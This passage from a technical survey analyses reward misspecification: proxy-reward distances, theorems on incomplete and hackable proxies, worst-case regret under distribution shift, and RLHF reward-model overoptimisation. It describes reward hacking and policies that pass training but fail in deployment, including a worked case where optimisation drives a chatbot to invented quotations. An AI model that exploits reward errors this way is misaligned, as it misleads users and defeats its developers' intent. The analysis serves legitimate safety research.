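In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. Estimates from samples are less reliable as absolute numbers. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is zero. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the reward and its opposite. The estimates still ranked all four alternative rewards in the expected order. Such estimates can help a designer choose between proxies, but using them in a formula for the maximum loss would give a misleading figure.

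### Proxies that leave something out

All of these distances require both reward functions, but often nobody can write down the intended one, and the proxy covers only the parts that are easy to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the loss this can cause. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. The human's utility increases with every attribute, but a shared constraint, such as limited time or attention, prevents all of them from being high at once. The proxy increases with some attributes and omits the rest. A robot changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. The model has no discounting and describes the state in which optimisation ends.

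One example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

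In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest when both attributes are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25, a loss of about 2.4.

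The loss is moderate because y can't go below zero. If y could fall to −100, the robot would reduce it to −100, because each reduction still frees up a little room for x. But x can never exceed 4.32, so utility would end near −96. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimum values. The condition is that this set is compact (closed and bounded), which roughly means that no attribute can change without limit before the state becomes either impossible or worse than u. If this holds for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

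The unlimited loss thus depends on the shared constraint, on an omitted attribute with a very low minimum, and on a robot that keeps making trades long after they stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does. Neth doubts this is practical, because designers usually omit attributes they can't measure.

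Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee harm when the minimum values are moderate. In the two-attribute example, a world that starts with x and y both at 2 has a utility of 4, and optimising the proxy raises it to 4.25. It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can obviously do harm in such a world. He proposes two replacements:

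- Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't reach the best state, so there is some regret.
- Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

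A world that starts with x and y both at 3 satisfies both conditions, and optimising the proxy lowers its utility from 6 to 4.25. The world that starts at 2 and 2 satisfies only the first. Neither condition always holds. If true utility were x + 2y and the constraint were x + y ≤ 5, the best plan would put everything into y, and optimising a proxy that counted only y would lose no utility.

Neth's conditions are easier to accept than compactness because they require only comparisons between states, not a numerical scale for utility. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion because, given the first theorem, it amounts to saying that the final state is worse than the present one. The dispute is then over two factual questions, whether the omitted attributes matter that much and whether the optimiser gets anywhere near the final state. Neth acknowledges that his results concern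 the long run and don't show how fast utility falls.

### Proxies that never misrank two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that designers can almost never avoid these calculations by finding an unhackable proxy. A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the intended reward. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning that every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities is also available. Then a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial intended reward can be unhackable only if the two are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all stochastic policies within any fixed distance of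 the best return, so excluding poor policies doesn't make other unhackable proxies possible.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards rank any policies differently, some change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. When the frequencies that policies can produce fill a region, the agent can always make a small change of this kind.

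Their example is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans, the proxy is unhackable, because a policy that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least one room, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead. The proxy becomes hackable if policies can be random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, by 1.5 to 0.6.

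The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable if the proxy misranks even one pair of policies, however small or unlikely the misranking. The per-step limit still applies to any such misranking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since an agent may never come across the policies that the proxy misranks.

Their second theorem gives an exception for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For such a set, every intended reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the intended reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, so the reward at the first such tie ranks some policies equally that the intended reward distinguishes, but it reverses no ranking.

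*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that this theorem needs one more condition: the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a proxy that gives equal value to two policies with different visit counts gives equal value to all of them, which makes it trivial. The original theorem included sets of two policies, where the condition always fails. A reward can rank two policies correctly, in reverse, or as equal, and none of these gives the kind of proxy the theorem promises. The paper calls the correction minor because most finite sets of policies satisfy the extra condition. The corrected theorem still guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer with a particular proxy has to check it against the policies the agent could learn.

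## Calculating the worst-case loss after deployment

The shares α and β and the loss C are enough to calculate how badly an agent that did well in training can do in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use them to define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which C-distinguishing environments are more common in deployment than in training (β > α). They focus mainly on shifts where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

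### A policy that passes training and fails in deployment

The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may produce any policy within the tolerance ε. If α is at most ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but has an average deployment return more than βC below the best possible.

The proof builds this policy, π, one environment at a time, which is possible because the policies in the theorem observe which environment they are in and can behave differently in each. In every C-distinguishing environment, π copies a proxy-optimal policy with a regret greater than C. Such a policy exists by the definition of C-distinguishing. In every other environment, π copies any proxy-optimal policy. π is therefore optimal for the proxy in every environment, including in deployment.

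Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the intended reward in every environment. Let V be a policy's average return in training, V_D its average return over the distinguishing training environments, and V_N its average return over the non-distinguishing ones.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| V(π) = αV_D(π) + (1 − α)V_N(π) | A share α of the training environments is distinguishing |
| = αV_D(π) + (1 − α)V_N(π*) | In a non-distinguishing environment, every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the intended reward |
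| ≥ (1 − α)V_N(π*) | Returns are never negative |
| = V(π*) − αV_D(π*) | The first line also holds for π* |
| ≥ V(π*) − α | Returns never exceed 1 |
| ≥ V(π*) − ε | α is at most ε |

So π is within the tolerance. For deployment, write V′ for the corresponding averages over deployment environments. Then

V′(π) = βV′_D(π) + (1 − β)V′_N(π*) < β(V′_D(π*) − C) + (1 − β)V′_N(π*) = V′(π*) − βC.

The inequality holds because π has a regret greater than C in every distinguishing environment, and β is greater than zero.

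Suppose that α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5. Only one training environment in 1,000 is distinguishing, so even if π earned nothing there, its average return would be at most 0.001 below the best, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, nine environments in ten are distinguishing and π loses more than 0.5 in each, so its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The values of α and ε determine only whether the theorem applies, while β and C determine the size of the loss. If distinguishing environments became ten times rarer in training, the figure of 0.45 would stay the same. This figure is only a minimum, because the actual loss is β times π's average regret in the distinguishing environments. In Cheese in the Corner, a proxy-optimal mouse can lose at least 0.88 in every distinguishing maze, and about 93 per cent of the deployment mazes are distinguishing, so the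 worst such mouse loses about 0.82 or more.

Such a loss is not necessarily harmful relative to Marklund and colleagues' baseline. If the best policy averages 0.9 and the baseline is 0.3, only a loss above 0.6 is detrimental, because it puts the agent below the baseline.

The theorem also requires every remaining environment to be non-distinguishing, which may not be true when C is positive. Suppose that in another 10 per cent of training environments, following the proxy loses some of the intended reward, but no more than 0.5. π could then lose up to another 0.05 in training by following the proxy there, five times the tolerance. The construction can avoid this by having π pursue the intended reward in those environments and the proxy in the C-distinguishing ones. Its training loss is then again at most 0.001, and its deployment loss still exceeds 0.45. π is no longer optimal for the proxy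 everywhere, but this doesn't matter to a designer who cares about the loss.

### Comparing the training loss with the tolerance

The condition that α is at most ε is stricter than necessary. The proof counts π's return in distinguishing environments as 0 and the best policy's return there as 1, which overstates the training loss. The exact training loss is αℓ, where ℓ is π's average regret in the distinguishing training environments. The policy is therefore within the tolerance whenever

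αℓ ≤ ε.

Since ℓ can't exceed 1, this always holds when α is at most ε, but it can also hold when α is much larger. In the first section's training mix, α was 0.01 and the mouse that stayed in the corner lost 0.009. If training stops within 0.0095 of the best return, α is greater than ε and the theorem doesn't apply, but that mouse's loss is still within the tolerance.

The difference grows as the loss per environment shrinks. The table uses ε = 0.01 and β = 0.9, and assumes that the policy's average regret in distinguishing environments is the same before and after deployment.

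| Average regret ℓ in distinguishing environments | Largest α at which the policy is within the tolerance | Deployment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.045 |

A proxy that causes only a small loss in each environment can thus stay within the training tolerance even when distinguishing environments are common. In the corridor with two keys, taking the wrong key first causes a loss of 0.171. A policy that makes this mistake stays within a tolerance of 0.01 until such corridors make up 5.8 per cent of training. Its deployment loss is then 0.15, much less than that of a policy that loses all the reward.

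The value of ℓ depends on which proxy-optimal policy's regret the designer uses. With the cheese two squares to the right, a mouse that stays in the corner loses 0.9, while one that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese loses only 0.513, though both are optimal for the proxy. If 1.5 per cent of training mazes are of this kind, the first mouse's training loss is 0.0135 and the second's is 0.0077. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore excludes only the first mouse, and the second still loses 0.46 in deployment if β is 0.9. A designer who checked only the largest regret would wrongly conclude that this tolerance excludes the proxy. Ruling out a proxy requires the smallest regret that a proxy-optimal policy can have, while estimating the damage requires the largest regret among the policies that remain within the tolerance.

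### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that the set of policies training may produce contains a bad one, but training may not find it. The set also always contains π*, which loses nothing. A designer with the values in the worked example can therefore conclude only that a training return within 0.01 of the best does not rule out a loss of 0.45.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about an agent that learns to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Failure is then certain for every agent that is optimal under that feedback on all distributions, because it gives the answers the evaluator would accept, including false ones. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Failure is then possible, because training that is indifferent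 between equally capable agents may produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the evaluator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem also shows that failure is possible, rather than certain.

It is also easy, perhaps too easy, to prove that a bad policy exists, because the proof only needs the fact that following the proxy loses no performance in non-distinguishing environments. The same argument shows that the tolerance allows a mouse that walks in circles whenever the cheese is in the seventh column, provided that such mazes make up no more than a share ε of training. Nobody expects training to produce that mouse, but the corner policy is more worrying because it is a simple rule that works in nearly all the training mazes, and networks may well learn simple rules more readily. This is a claim about inductive bias, however, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of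 the theorem.

Even the starting point of training can matter. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which training changes only the weights of a fixed mixture of policies. They prove that if two policies tie for the best training reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead.

The result also applies only to training that maximises average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately minimising the largest expected regret would rule out these policies.

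### A limit that holds for every policy within the tolerance

To rule out a large loss, a designer needs an upper limit on the loss that applies to every policy training may produce, whether or not it follows the proxy. Such a limit exists if the shift changes only the shares of the two classes, not the mix of environments within each. Deployment then has more mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but the relative frequencies of cheese positions and wall layouts within that group stay the same.

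Let g_D and g_N be a policy's average regret in distinguishing and non-distinguishing environments. These averages are the same in training and deployment, because the mix within each class is the same. If the policy is within ε of the best training return, then

αg_D + (1 − α)g_N ≤ ε.

Its deployment regret is βg_D + (1 − β)g_N. Moving from training to deployment multiplies the first term by β/α, which is more than 1, and the second by (1 − β)/(1 − α), which is less than 1. The whole sum therefore grows by a factor of at most β/α:

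deployment regret ≤ (β/α) × ε.

With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.18 if α is 0.05 and 0.045 if α is 0.2. These match the deployment losses in the last two rows of the table above, so some policies reach the limit exactly, and no tighter limit is possible from these values alone. A policy can reach the limit without following the proxy everywhere. For example, when α is 0.05, a policy that earns nothing in a fifth of the distinguishing environments, where the best return is 1, and behaves perfectly elsewhere has a training loss of 0.01 and a deployment loss of 0.18.

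When α is 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 9, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. A better limit for α below ε comes from supposing that the policy loses everything in the distinguishing environments and spends the rest of its tolerance in the others:

deployment regret ≤ β + (1 − β)(ε − α)/(1 − α).

In the worked example, the worst policy within the tolerance loses between 0.45 and about 0.901. Its exact loss depends on how much return the distinguishing environments offer.

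A designer can also use the formula to set a target for training. If α is 0.001 and β is 0.9, keeping deployment regret below 0.05 requires training to within 0.000056 of the best return. If ε stays at 0.01, the same limit requires raising α to 0.18. In a simulator, adding mazes with the cheese moved will often be easier than making training nearly 200 times more precise.

Because α is in the denominator, errors in estimating it have a large effect when it is small. If a designer finds 10 distinguishing environments in a sample of 3,000, the estimated share is 0.33 per cent, but the lower 95 per cent limit is 0.18 per cent. With ε at 0.001 and β cautiously set to 1, deployment regret is at most 0.30 using the estimate, or 0.56 using the lower limit. To show that a bad policy is possible, the designer should instead use the upper limit for α, which is 0.56 per cent in this sample, so the theorem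 would apply at a tolerance of 0.01.

### Limits based on how much more likely an environment becomes

The limit of βε/α is a special case of a more general one. Write p(θ) for the probability of an environment in training and q(θ) for its probability in deployment, and suppose that q(θ) is never more than B times p(θ). Regret is never negative, so

deployment regret = Σ q(θ)G(π; θ) ≤ B × Σ p(θ)G(π; θ) ≤ Bε.

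When only the shares of the two classes change, the largest ratio is β/α, which gives the earlier formula.

This derivation doesn't involve a proxy, so the limit also covers proxies that nobody listed and failures that involve no proxy. But the designer has to limit the ratio for every environment, not just the overall share of one class.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments meet this condition by design. In training, a share α of the mazes comes from one generator and the rest from another. In deployment, all the mazes come from the first generator. No maze can therefore be more than 1/α times as likely in deployment as in training, even though some of the first generator's mazes are non-distinguishing. If α is 10 per cent, a policy with an average training regret of 0.01 can have a deployment regret of at most 0.1.

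The mix within a class may change too. Suppose that 20 per cent of the training mazes are distinguishing, spread evenly over 100 cheese positions, and that in 90 per cent of deployment mazes the cheese is in one particular position from that group. The ratio of the two shares is 4.5, which would limit regret to 0.045 at a tolerance of 0.01. But that position accounts for only 0.2 per cent of training mazes, so the correct value of B is 450 and Bε gives no useful limit. A mouse that fails only there loses at most 0.002 in training and up to 0.9 in deployment. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, some of the agents they had trained had blind spots of this kind.

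Agarwal and Zhang (2022) use the same description for prediction problems in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They treat deployment as a reweighting of the training data in which no weight exceeds B. With n training samples, the worst-case regret of their method exceeds the lowest achievable value by a term of order B/√n. If B rises from 4.5 to 18, keeping that term the same size takes 16 times as many samples.

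Reinforcement learning theory applies similar ratios to states and actions within an environment. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* uses the distribution mismatch coefficient, which compares how often a policy visits each state with that state's probability under the distribution used for training. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the single-policy concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Both coefficients depend on the policy because its actions affect which states it reaches, whereas the mouse's actions don't affect which maze it is placed in, so one value of B covers every policy.

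### A sharper limit for a trained policy

Before training, the designer knows only that the policy will be within ε of the best, but after training, the designer can measure its regret in each environment. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the standard result that, among all groups making up at least a given share of the training distribution, the highest average loss is the average over the worst cases that make up that share. If deployment makes no environment more than B times as likely as it was in training, the deployment distribution is a group with a share of at least 1/B. The worst possible deployment regret is therefore exactly the policy's average regret over the worst 1/B of the training distribution.

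For B = 18, that is the worst 5.6 per cent. The three policies below all have an average training regret of 0.01, so the general limit for each is 0.18.

| Regret in training environments | Worst possible deployment regret |
|---|---|
| 0.01 in every environment | 0.01 |
| 0.1 in 10% of environments, 0 in the rest | 0.10 |
| 0.5 in 2% of environments, 0 in the rest | 0.18 |

The general limit is exact only when all of a policy's regret falls within a share of 1/B or less of the training mazes. The corner policy meets this condition because it performs perfectly in most training mazes and fails completely in a few. A policy that is slightly inefficient in every maze has a much smaller worst-case loss from a shift, even with the same training return.

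Li and colleagues also suggest starting with the largest acceptable loss and finding the smallest group for which the worst case stays below it. If the limit is 0.05, the second and third policies in the table both reach it when the group's share is 20 per cent, so either is acceptable as long as no environment becomes more than five times as likely. A designer who can't say how far deployment will differ can base B on the size of the smallest group that matters. In a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5 per cent, which corresponds to B = 20.

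These estimates need a sample of environments that were not used in training. They also need each environment's average regret, because ranking single episodes would treat bad luck as a property of the environment. Li and colleagues handle this by first fitting a model that predicts the average loss for each kind of case. Even then, a large B makes the estimate unreliable. With B at 900, the ratio in the worked example, a sample of 3,000 environments leaves only three or four in the tail.

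### When the agent can't see the whole environment

The limits so far assume that an agent whose average return is ε below the best average return has an average regret of ε. When the agent sees only part of the environment, its average regret also includes regret that no policy can avoid, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call irreducible regret.

Suppose the cheese is on the left in 90 per cent of training mazes and on the right in the others, but the mouse can't see it. The mouse earns 1 for choosing the correct side and 0 otherwise. The best policy always goes left and averages 0.9. Its average regret is 0.1, because a mouse that knew the side would always earn 1. Its shortfall from the best return attainable without seeing the cheese is zero. If deployment reverses the proportions, this policy averages 0.1, while one that always goes right averages 0.9.

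Here ε is zero and B is 9, so Bε wrongly gives a worst-case loss of zero. The correct calculation multiplies the whole training regret, 0.1, by 9 and subtracts the irreducible deployment regret, also 0.1. The result, 0.8, is exactly the loss. More precise optimisation can't reduce it, because the policy was already the best for the training distribution.

### When training contains no distinguishing environments

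If α is zero, as in the original CoinRun experiment, the ratio β/α is infinite and gives no limit. The theorem applies at every tolerance, including zero, because the policy it constructs has exactly the same training return as π*.

The loss can be small even when the ratio is infinite. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which training covers n equally likely cases and testing adds one more. The ratio is infinite for the new case, but the paper's error bound stays finite and shrinks as n grows. Regret is also limited, because the new case makes up only 1/(n + 1) of deployment and can add at most that much to the average. With 99 familiar environments, one new one and a tolerance of 0.01, deployment regret is at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 0.02.

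More generally, suppose that a share u of deployment consists of environments that never occur in training, and that the rest are at most B times as likely as before. Then

deployment regret ≤ Bε + u.

When α is zero and the mix of non-distinguishing environments is unchanged, u equals β and B equals 1 − β. If β is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the limit on the loss is 0.901. Perfect optimisation in training would lower it only to 0.9.

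## Bounding the loss from a reward learned from data

The calculations so far apply when the designer can write down the reward used in training. For many tasks nobody can, so developers estimate a reward from examples of human judgement. The estimate is a proxy with errors in unknown places, and the designer usually knows at best their average size over some dataset. Using that average to bound regret again requires comparing how likely each case is before and after a shift, but here the policy's own optimisation causes the shift.

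### Fitting a reward, then optimising against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person who compares responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x picks y₁ with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where r is the reward that expresses the person's preferences. If y₁ is better by 1, the person picks it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers look for the reward model r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, the choices reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities.

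When developers then train the chatbot's policy π against r̂, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀, so training maximises

(average of r̂ under π) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses that π produces, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/λ).

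Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call this an exponential tilt in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. With λ = 0.1, if one response scores 1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000, so a response that was very rare under π₀ can become common.

### Splitting the regret

Suppose that each response is a single action with an intended reward between 0 and 1. V(π) is then the average intended reward of a policy's responses, and V̂(π) is their average score under r̂. Let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting both scores gives

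V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much r̂ underestimates the best policy, and the last is how much it overestimates the chosen one. The middle bracket is at most ε if training stops within ε of the highest possible score. With a KL penalty and perfect optimisation, it is at most λ × KL(π* ‖ π₀), the penalty on the best policy for differing from the original one.

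A bound on the loss must account for how much r̂ underrates better policies, as well as how much it overrates the chosen one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), which studies agents that plan with a learned model, gives an example in which the agent chooses a safe action worth 1/2 on average. The model predicts that value exactly, so it doesn't overrate the chosen policy. The agent still has regret because the model underrates a better action that lies outside the data.

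### From average error to a limit on regret

Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's data, and let e = r̂ − r be the error on each response. The mean squared error, MSE, is the average of e² over D. Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under D. Then

|V̂(π) − V(π)| = |E_π[e]| = |E_D[w × e]| ≤ √E_D[w²] × √E_D[e²].

The second equality reweights the data so that a response twice as common under π counts twice. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values. E_D[w²] is the coverage coefficient, κ(π). It equals 1 when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the data, and it increases as the policy moves away. Applying the inequality to both policies gives

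regret ≤ (√κ(π*) + √κ(π̂)) × √MSE + ε.

The coverage coefficient κ is also the average of w over the policy's responses, so it never exceeds B, the largest ratio. Suppose that 1 per cent of a policy's responses come from a region that holds 0.01 per cent of the data, and that the other responses are distributed like the rest of the data. Then B is 100, but κ is about 2. With an MSE of 0.0001, the policy's score is wrong by at most 0.014, whereas using B in place of κ would give a bound of 0.1.

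For an agent that acts over many steps, the same derivation works with the occupancy measure from the first section, and the limit on each policy's error is 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

If a policy produces responses that D never contains, κ is infinite. As with unseen environments, if these make up a share u of the policy's responses, they add at most u to the error. More often, κ is finite but very large. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* describes an agent that chooses a string of L symbols, using a model that is right about every string except the one that is all zeros. The agent chooses that string and loses 1/4. The largest ratio is 2ᴸ, which is more than a billion for 30 symbols.

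### An error on one response in 10,000

Suppose that 0.01 per cent of the original policy's responses to a prompt contain an invented quotation. The true reward for these responses is 0, but the reward model assigns them 1. For all other responses, both rewards are 0.5. The MSE is 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001, so the reward model looks very accurate. The table shows how the policy changes as the penalty weakens.

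| Penalty λ | Responses with an invented quotation | Average score | Average true reward | κ | Limit on the error, √(κ × MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 | 3.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.07 | 11% | 0.556 | 0.444 | 127 | 0.113 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.844 | 0.156 | 4,730 | 0.688 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 9,988 | 0.999 |

A policy that produces only responses in the region makes each of them 10,000 times as likely as before. Its coverage coefficient κ is 0.0001 × 10,000² = 10,000, so the limit on the error is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The actual error is also 1, so κ and the MSE alone cannot give a tighter limit.

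The policy's regret is only 0.5 because the other responses deserve a reward of no more than 0.5. If they deserved and received 0.99, the regret would be 0.99, but responses with invented quotations would score only 0.01 higher than the rest. They would not make up most of the responses until λ fell to about 0.001. In this example, the errors that cause the most regret also need the most optimisation to exploit.

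Labelling more ordinary responses is an inefficient way to find the error. A random sample of 10,000 responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the invented quotations. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar case, with one good output and many rare bad ones that the proxy overrates. If each bad output needs its own correction, a sample of typical outputs leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

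They also prove a limit without a square root for regret measured with the KL penalty included. This limit is the variance of the error times the largest probability ratio, divided by 2λ. The largest ratio is taken over policies between the one that is optimal for r̂ and the one that is optimal for r. Halving every error cuts the limit to a quarter if the ratio stays the same. In the example, the limit is 0.073 at λ = 0.1, where the actual regret is 0.013. At λ = 0.05 the limit is 6.9, which is useless.

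The shift can occur without training. In Best-of-N sampling, a chatbot draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one that scores highest. With N = 100, the chance of returning an invented quotation is 1 per cent, but with N = 10,000 it is 63 per cent. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same pattern on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N at first and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

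### Errors that don't change the ranking

The MSE can also be large when a reward model is perfectly good for choosing responses. If r̂ adds 0.3 to every response to a prompt, it underrates the best policy by 0.3 less and overrates the chosen one by 0.3 more, so the two changes cancel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore centre the error by subtracting its average for each prompt. When the policy always picks the highest-scoring response, the same argument then gives

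regret ≤ (√(κ(π*) − 1) + √(κ(π̂) − 1)) × √(centred MSE).

Before training, the designer doesn't know which policy will result. Lee and colleagues therefore use a larger coefficient, which covers every response that some candidate reward model could rank first.

They also construct a case in which the reward model with the lower MSE makes the worse choices. There are two prompts and two possible responses, A and B:

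| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for prompt 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Reward for prompt 2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Scores from model 1, for either prompt | 0.125 | 0 |
| Scores from model 2, for either prompt | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

A is better than B by 0.125 for both prompts. But three-quarters of the data on A come from prompt 2, where all rewards are low, and three-quarters of the data on B come from prompt 1. Model 2 fits these data better, with an MSE of 0.105 against 0.281 for model 1, but it ranks B first for both prompts. With enough prompts, a developer who fits the rewards directly will almost certainly choose model 2 and lose 0.125 per prompt. Fitting the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt selects model 1, whose centred error is zero.

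### Changes in prompts and changes in responses

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz limit to chatbots. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy never produces a prompt–response pair with zero probability in the reward model's data, that κ is finite, and that the MSE on those data is bounded. Under these assumptions, the policy's training objective under r̂ differs from the same objective under the intended reward by at most √κ × √MSE. The KL penalty is the same in both, so it cancels. (Their "coverage coefficient" is already the square root, so their formula has no second root over it.)

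This result bounds the error on one given policy. Bounding regret also requires a bound on the error on the best policy, as in the split above.

Tang and colleagues also separate the two kinds of distribution shift described in the first section, by showing that √κ is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses. Suppose that 1 per cent of the labelled prompts are medical questions but 10 per cent of the prompts in use are. The prompt factor is √(0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99), or about 1.35. If optimisation gives a response factor of 10, the product is 13.5, and an MSE of 0.0001 allows an error of up to 0.135. The response factor comes from the prompt on which the policy has moved furthest, so a single badly shifted prompt can make the limit very loose. Separating the factors helps in deciding whether to collect labels on the new prompts or on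 the policy's new responses.

Their full bound also includes the error from estimating the objective on a finite sample of prompts and responses, and the error from capping log(π/π₀), which is commonly done to keep rare extreme values from destabilising training. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, λ = 0.05 and a cap of 10, the sampling error is at most 0.044 with 95 per cent confidence. More evaluation prompts would reduce the sampling error but leave the error of 0.135 unchanged.

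The main practical obstacle is measuring the MSE, which compares r̂ with the intended reward. Pairwise choices don't reveal the intended reward of any single response, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't observe it directly.

### Worst cases for every method

A better training method can't remove the dependence on coverage in the worst case. Huang and colleagues consider one prompt and a fixed reward model. A method may draw as many responses from π₀ as it likes and look up all their scores, but it gets no new information about the intended reward. For any κ from 16 up to the largest value that a policy can reach, they prove that some combination of intended reward, reward model and comparison policy makes the method fall short of the comparison policy by at least

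¼ × √(κ × MSE).

The comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of at most κ. If κ is 100 and the MSE is 0.0001, the loss is at least 0.025, a quarter of the upper bound of 0.1 that Cauchy–Schwarz gives for the error on that policy. This is because many intended rewards fit the same scores and average error, and any choice of response does badly under at least one of them.

Lee and colleagues let the method do its own learning. It receives N noisy numerical ratings from a fixed dataset and may turn them into a policy in any way, with or without a reward model. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

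- Rewards and ratings lie between 0 and R, and the rating noise averages zero.
- The coverage coefficient is at most κ, where κ is at least 2.
- There are 2ᵈ candidate reward functions, and N is at least κd.
- The best candidate has an MSE of exactly m, which is at most R²/(32κ).

For every method, there is then a task with two responses per prompt, and an intended reward, for which the average regret is at least

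(1/48) × (√(κm) + R√(κd/N)).

With κ = 100, m = 0.0001, R = 1, d = 10 and N = 10,000, the unavoidable loss is about 0.009. The constant in the theorem is small, so the theorem is more informative about how the loss grows than about its size. Quadrupling κ doubles the unavoidable loss if the assumptions still hold.

More data reduce the second term but not the first, which reflects the limits of the candidates. The first term depends on allowing any kind of misfit. If some candidate gets every difference between responses right, fitting those differences removes the first term. The hard task needs more prompts as N grows, so the theorem doesn't show that a fixed task stays this hard as ratings accumulate.

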